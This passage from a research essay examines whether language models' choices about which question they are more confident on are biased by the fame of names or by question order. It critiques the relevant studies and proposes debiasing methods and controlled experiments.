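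However, the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that the models lack self-knowledge, because the scores for their responses are a poor measure of how much they know. A response can cover most of a short, general reference answer more easily than a long, detailed one. Li and Shi say that these scores can't be used to compare depth of knowledge across names. When the scores for two names differed, the models chose the higher-scoring name only 34% to 40% of the time, less often than chance. It seems more likely that the scores are misleading than that models systematically choose the name they know less about.

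The record is also noisy, since it comes from one response per name, while each name appeared in about 17 comparisons per model. Noise alone could make a model's ranking agree better with other models' rankings than with its own record. Models' rankings should also agree somewhat because models tend to know the same things. Across all 36 models, the choice of entity explained 56% of the variation in recognition, and the choice of model explained only 9%.

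Restricting the analysis to recognised names may also have hidden a real correlation. Suppose two measures correlate at 0.6 over their full range, and the selected cases have only 30% of the original spread in one of them. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, the correlation falls to about 0.22. The correlation with NameRank covered all the real entities with enough comparisons, so it didn't have this problem.

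The question "which do you know more about?" also made fame relevant, because a model usually knows more facts about a famous person. A ranking that follows fame can therefore be a good answer to that question, but it doesn't show that the model would be more confident in a wrong answer about the more famous person.

A better test uses pairs in which the model had recognised only the less widely known name, as measured by NameRank. The models chose the more widely known name in only 0% to 9% of these pairs and the one they had recognised in 36% to 65%. In most of the rest, they answered that they knew neither. When they did choose a name, they chose the more widely known one at most about a fifth of the time.

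This is evidence against a strong effect of fame, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. The models chose the recognised name in 63% to 74% of all pairs with one recognised and one unrecognised name, so they chose it less often when the unrecognised name was better known. Each model had only 14 to 69 of these conflicting pairs, which makes the percentages for them uncertain.

Fame could also have much less effect when a model may answer "neither" than when it must choose. Shrivastava and colleagues required the model to choose one of the two questions. One of the three models here answered "neither" for 64% of the conflicting pairs, and nobody knows which name it would have chosen if forced.

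Models rarely claimed falsely to know unfamiliar names. When a fictional entity was paired with one the model had recognised, the model favoured the fictional one or tied the two in only one of 684 pairs.

### Confidence across programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and reported more overconfidence on questions about rare languages, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, than on questions about Python or JavaScript. This seems to conflict with the idea that familiarity raises confidence.

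But the level of confidence and its gap from accuracy are different things, as these made-up figures show:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Ceylon | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The model is more confident about Python, the familiar language, but overestimates its accuracy more on Ceylon, the unfamiliar one. This happens whenever confidence varies less than accuracy does between the two languages. The pattern neither supports nor contradicts familiarity bias, which would require the model's confidence to differ between Python and Ceylon questions that it is equally likely to answer correctly.

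The study's relative measure, the average rescaled score minus accuracy, can make a model seem overconfident in languages where it performs poorly, just as it can make weak models seem overconfident. If the model compares questions only within a language, the average Elo score will tend to be around 0.5 in every language. The model would then seem overconfident by 10 points in Ceylon and underconfident by 40 in Python, whatever its actual confidence.

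The paper doesn't specify whether the comparisons cross languages. If they do, the average scores can differ between languages, but how far apart they are still depends on the rescaling. Average scores of 0.6 for Python and 0.4 for Ceylon would rank the languages correctly, yet the model would appear underconfident by 30 points on Python and well calibrated on Ceylon.

The paper's text defines overestimation as perceived minus actual performance, but its tables label it "AC - RC", or absolute confidence minus relative confidence. That difference doesn't include accuracy. Its reported rank correlation with accuracy is 0.775, so absolute confidence exceeds relative confidence by more in languages the model is better at. If relative confidence is close to 0.5 everywhere, this shows only that stated confidence tends to be higher where accuracy is higher, as it should be.

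One table gives identical correlations and p-values for the comparison of languages and the comparison of models. The p-value of about 0.00000002 fits 37 languages. With six models, a rank correlation of 0.775 would have a p-value of roughly 0.1, so the row for models is probably a mistake.

The result most relevant to familiarity relates confidence to how rare a language is. The paper reports correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 with three popularity rankings and presents them as evidence that rarity predicts overconfidence. But the table's title refers to perceived performance, not overconfidence. The paper also doesn't specify whether a high rank number means a common language or a rare one, so the correlations could mean that models are more confident about common languages or about rare ones.

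The researchers also trained models on a single language, which could test the effect of familiarity. However, training on a language both makes it more familiar and improves the model's answers, and the paper reports only the same ambiguous correlation, which rose to 0.92. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have compared confidence before and after training on questions where accuracy hadn't changed.

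### The effect of order

The order of two questions in a prompt can also change which one the language model prefers. In the simple model, this effect adds a constant c to the difference in pull, in favour of the question listed first. If c is 0.5, the language model prefers question 1 in 79% of cases when it comes first and in 57% when it comes second.

Order effects vary widely between models and tasks. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares models on political science tasks, presented each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed 8.8% of the choices in one study and 8.5% in another. The model chose the second statement more often in the first study but chose the two positions almost equally often in the other, so a correction estimated on one task may not work on another. NameRank's three models made the same choice in 85% to 90% of the pairs that Li and Shi repeated in reverse.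 *LCES* (2025), which had models grade essays by comparing them, found that Mistral-7B changed its choice in 51.4% of pairs from one essay collection.

The order in which a model sees two options can affect its confidence even if its choice doesn't change. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original machine learning proposal from a tampered one. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, their stated confidence often differed between the two. The effect was strongest in Anthropic's Opus models. Gemini 3.1 Pro always reported high confidence, so the test couldn't show whether order affected its confidence.

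In the 2025 Stanford experiments, question order probably added a little noise. In the published pseudocode, each question comes first in its own 15 comparisons and second whenever another question draws it as an opponent, which happens 15 times on average and typically 11 to 19 times. A question drawn 11 times comes first in 58% of its comparisons, while one drawn 19 times comes first in 44%. With c at 0.5, their win rates against equally strong opponents would differ by about 3 percentage points, less than the ordinary sampling error. Shrivastava and colleagues don't report testing the reversed order, so the actual size of c is unknown.

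Repeating the same prompt doesn't help reveal uncertain choices, because order effects recur each time. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the model picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons. Reversing the order of the questions reveals more uncertain choices, but researchers then have to decide how to treat pairs where the choice changes.

One option is to average the two orders. In the example, question 1 would then win 68% of the time, close to the 69% without an order effect. The small drop is systematic. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that averaging makes a model seem less sensitive to differences in quality. When the items are close in quality, the fitted sensitivity is approximately

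true sensitivity × (1 − D²),

where D is the chance that the model picks the first of two equally good items minus the chance that it picks the second. A model that picks the first item 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its fitted sensitivity is only 36% of the true value. If one model makes all the comparisons, this shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their expected order. It matters more when researchers combine or compare several models.

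Liu and colleagues estimate the order effect as a separate term in the Bradley-Terry model. Including this term reduced prediction error on new judgments by 14% to 23% across four datasets. They can separate the order effect because the same item can appear first in one prompt and second in another, whereas the fame of the name in a question stays fixed.

Another option is to discard every pair where the choice changes when the order is swapped. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of models' research ideas, does this and reports those pairs separately as ones the judge couldn't resolve. In the simple model, if the two choices are independent, discarding these pairs removes the order effect entirely but doubles the difference in pull from 0.8 to 1.6. Question 1 would then win 83% of the remaining comparisons instead of 69%. The ranking would therefore seem more certain, even though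 fame would still bias it.

### Remedies and their costs

Presenting the two questions in both orders controls for the effect of position, but reducing the effect of fame requires other methods. No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on models' confidence preferences, though researchers have tested some of them on related comparisons.

| Remedy | Main cost | Tested so far |
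|---|---|---|
| Ask in both orders | Twice as many calls, and fame bias remains | Yes, on statements, essays, answers and recognition of names |
| Compare only questions of similar fame | No ranking across levels of fame | No |
| Add fame to the statistical model | May treat real knowledge as bias | Only for other biases, such as a preference for elaborate answers |
| Anchor on questions with known outcomes | Needs graded answers | Only for other biases, such as a preference for elaborate answers |

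If two questions are equally famous, b × f is the same for both and cancels when their scores are compared. A developer could sort questions into narrow bands of fame and compare them only within each band. But a user then couldn't compare scores from different bands, such as those for an answer about Darwin and one about Aspdin.

Linking the bands would bring the bias back. Suppose ten questions run from a fame of 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and the model compares only neighbours. Fame adds 0.2 to each difference, which totals 1.8 over nine steps, the same as in a direct comparison of the first and last questions. Bradley-Terry combines these differences, so it still recovers u. To rank questions across bands without this bias, the developer would need to know how accurate the model is in each band.

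A Bradley-Terry model can include fame as a covariate, a measured property that the model takes into account, by adding a term b × f. The comparisons alone can't show how much of a question's tendency to be chosen comes from fame, so the result depends on an assumption, usually that fame and quality are unrelated.

Xu and colleagues found that such a correction worked well when they made this assumption true. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the best answers it found rose from 0.50 to 0.82. But with an unbiased simulated judge, the correction lowered that share from 0.86 to 0.79. It also did harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

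Assuming that fame and knowledge are unrelated is risky because they are clearly related. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering famous questions correctly and a 0.6 chance for obscure ones, and its preferences between questions depend only on those chances. An analysis based on this assumption could attribute the model's whole preference for famous questions to bias and remove a useful signal. PopDebias, which corrects for the popularity of answer options, faces a similar risk when the famous option is right.

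A developer can get the missing information from questions with known answers. They would sample the model's answers to each question many times to estimate k, then find the values of a and b that best explain the model's preferences among the questions. If b turned out to be 2, subtracting 2 × f would change the pulls of questions 1 and 2 from 2.8 and 2.0 to 0.8 and 1.8, which puts the questions in the right order.

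The estimate of b has to be fairly accurate. If the developer used 3 instead of 2, the correction would lower the score for the famous question from 3.8 to 0.8, but the score for the obscure question, which the model knows equally well, only from 2.0 to 1.7. This would introduce a bias against famous names. The right b may also vary between topics, models and prompts.

Xu and colleagues used known outcomes more cautiously, to decide whether to apply a correction. Their method checks whether the correction improves agreement with a few trusted labels. With at least ten labels, it never wrongly applied a correction in 6,000 decisions, but their sample only rules out error rates above about 6%.

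They also tested a design that doesn't need trusted labels. The judge sees a plain and an elaborate version of the same content, and since the quality is the same, a preference for one version reveals the bias. This design is hard to apply to fame, because changing the name usually changes the question. A question could refer to Darwin as "the naturalist on HMS Beagle's second voyage", but that description is also familiar, and the model would have to work out who it means before answering.

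### An experiment that would isolate the bias

The most direct test would compare famous and obscure questions that a model is equally likely to answer correctly:

1. Ask a model several hundred questions about famous and obscure subjects, sampling each answer many times and in several wordings to estimate k.
2. Pair each famous question with an obscure one that has nearly the same k. The pairs should also match in the type of fact, the length of the question, how consistently the model answers and how well other models do.
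3. Fix one answer to each question, with both answers in a pair either right or wrong. Ask which answer the model is more confident about, in both orders.
4. Repeat the comparison without showing the answers, but keep the rest of the wording as close as possible.

Without familiarity bias, the model should choose the famous question about half the time. If it actually chose the famous question 55% of the time, a test would need about 780 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. One version of the test could require a choice, and another could also allow the answer "equally confident". Comparing the two would show whether fame mainly acts as a tie-breaker.

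Matching questions using too few samples in the first step can make an unbiased model look biased. Suppose the model answers 85% of the famous questions correctly and 60% of the obscure ones, and gets six out of eight attempts right on one question from each group. Its true accuracy is probably above 75% on the famous question and below 75% on the obscure one. If we weight each group's average as four extra samples, the best estimates are 78% and 70%, so even an unbiased model would have good reason to prefer the famous question. With 30 out of 40 attempts right on each, the estimates are 76% and 74%, so the pair is much better matched.

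A stronger experiment would set familiarity and knowledge by training instead of relying on matched questions. Researchers could invent several hundred people and randomly assign each to one of four groups, like the four questions in the table above. They would then train an open model further on text that mentions some names often and others rarely. The text would include the fact needed to answer the question for only half of the frequently mentioned people and half of the rarely mentioned ones. This resembles the arithmetic experiments by Schunn and colleagues, in which participants saw some problems repeatedly but mostly didn't learn the answers.

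The researchers would still have to measure k after training, because seeing a name often might make its fact easier or harder to recall. They could then estimate how the model's preferences depend on k and on the number of mentions. If the model preferred frequently mentioned names at the same k, familiarity would be the cause, since the researchers had assigned the names at random. They could also ask the model to state its confidence in each of the same answers separately, to see whether comparing two questions makes this bias larger or smaller.
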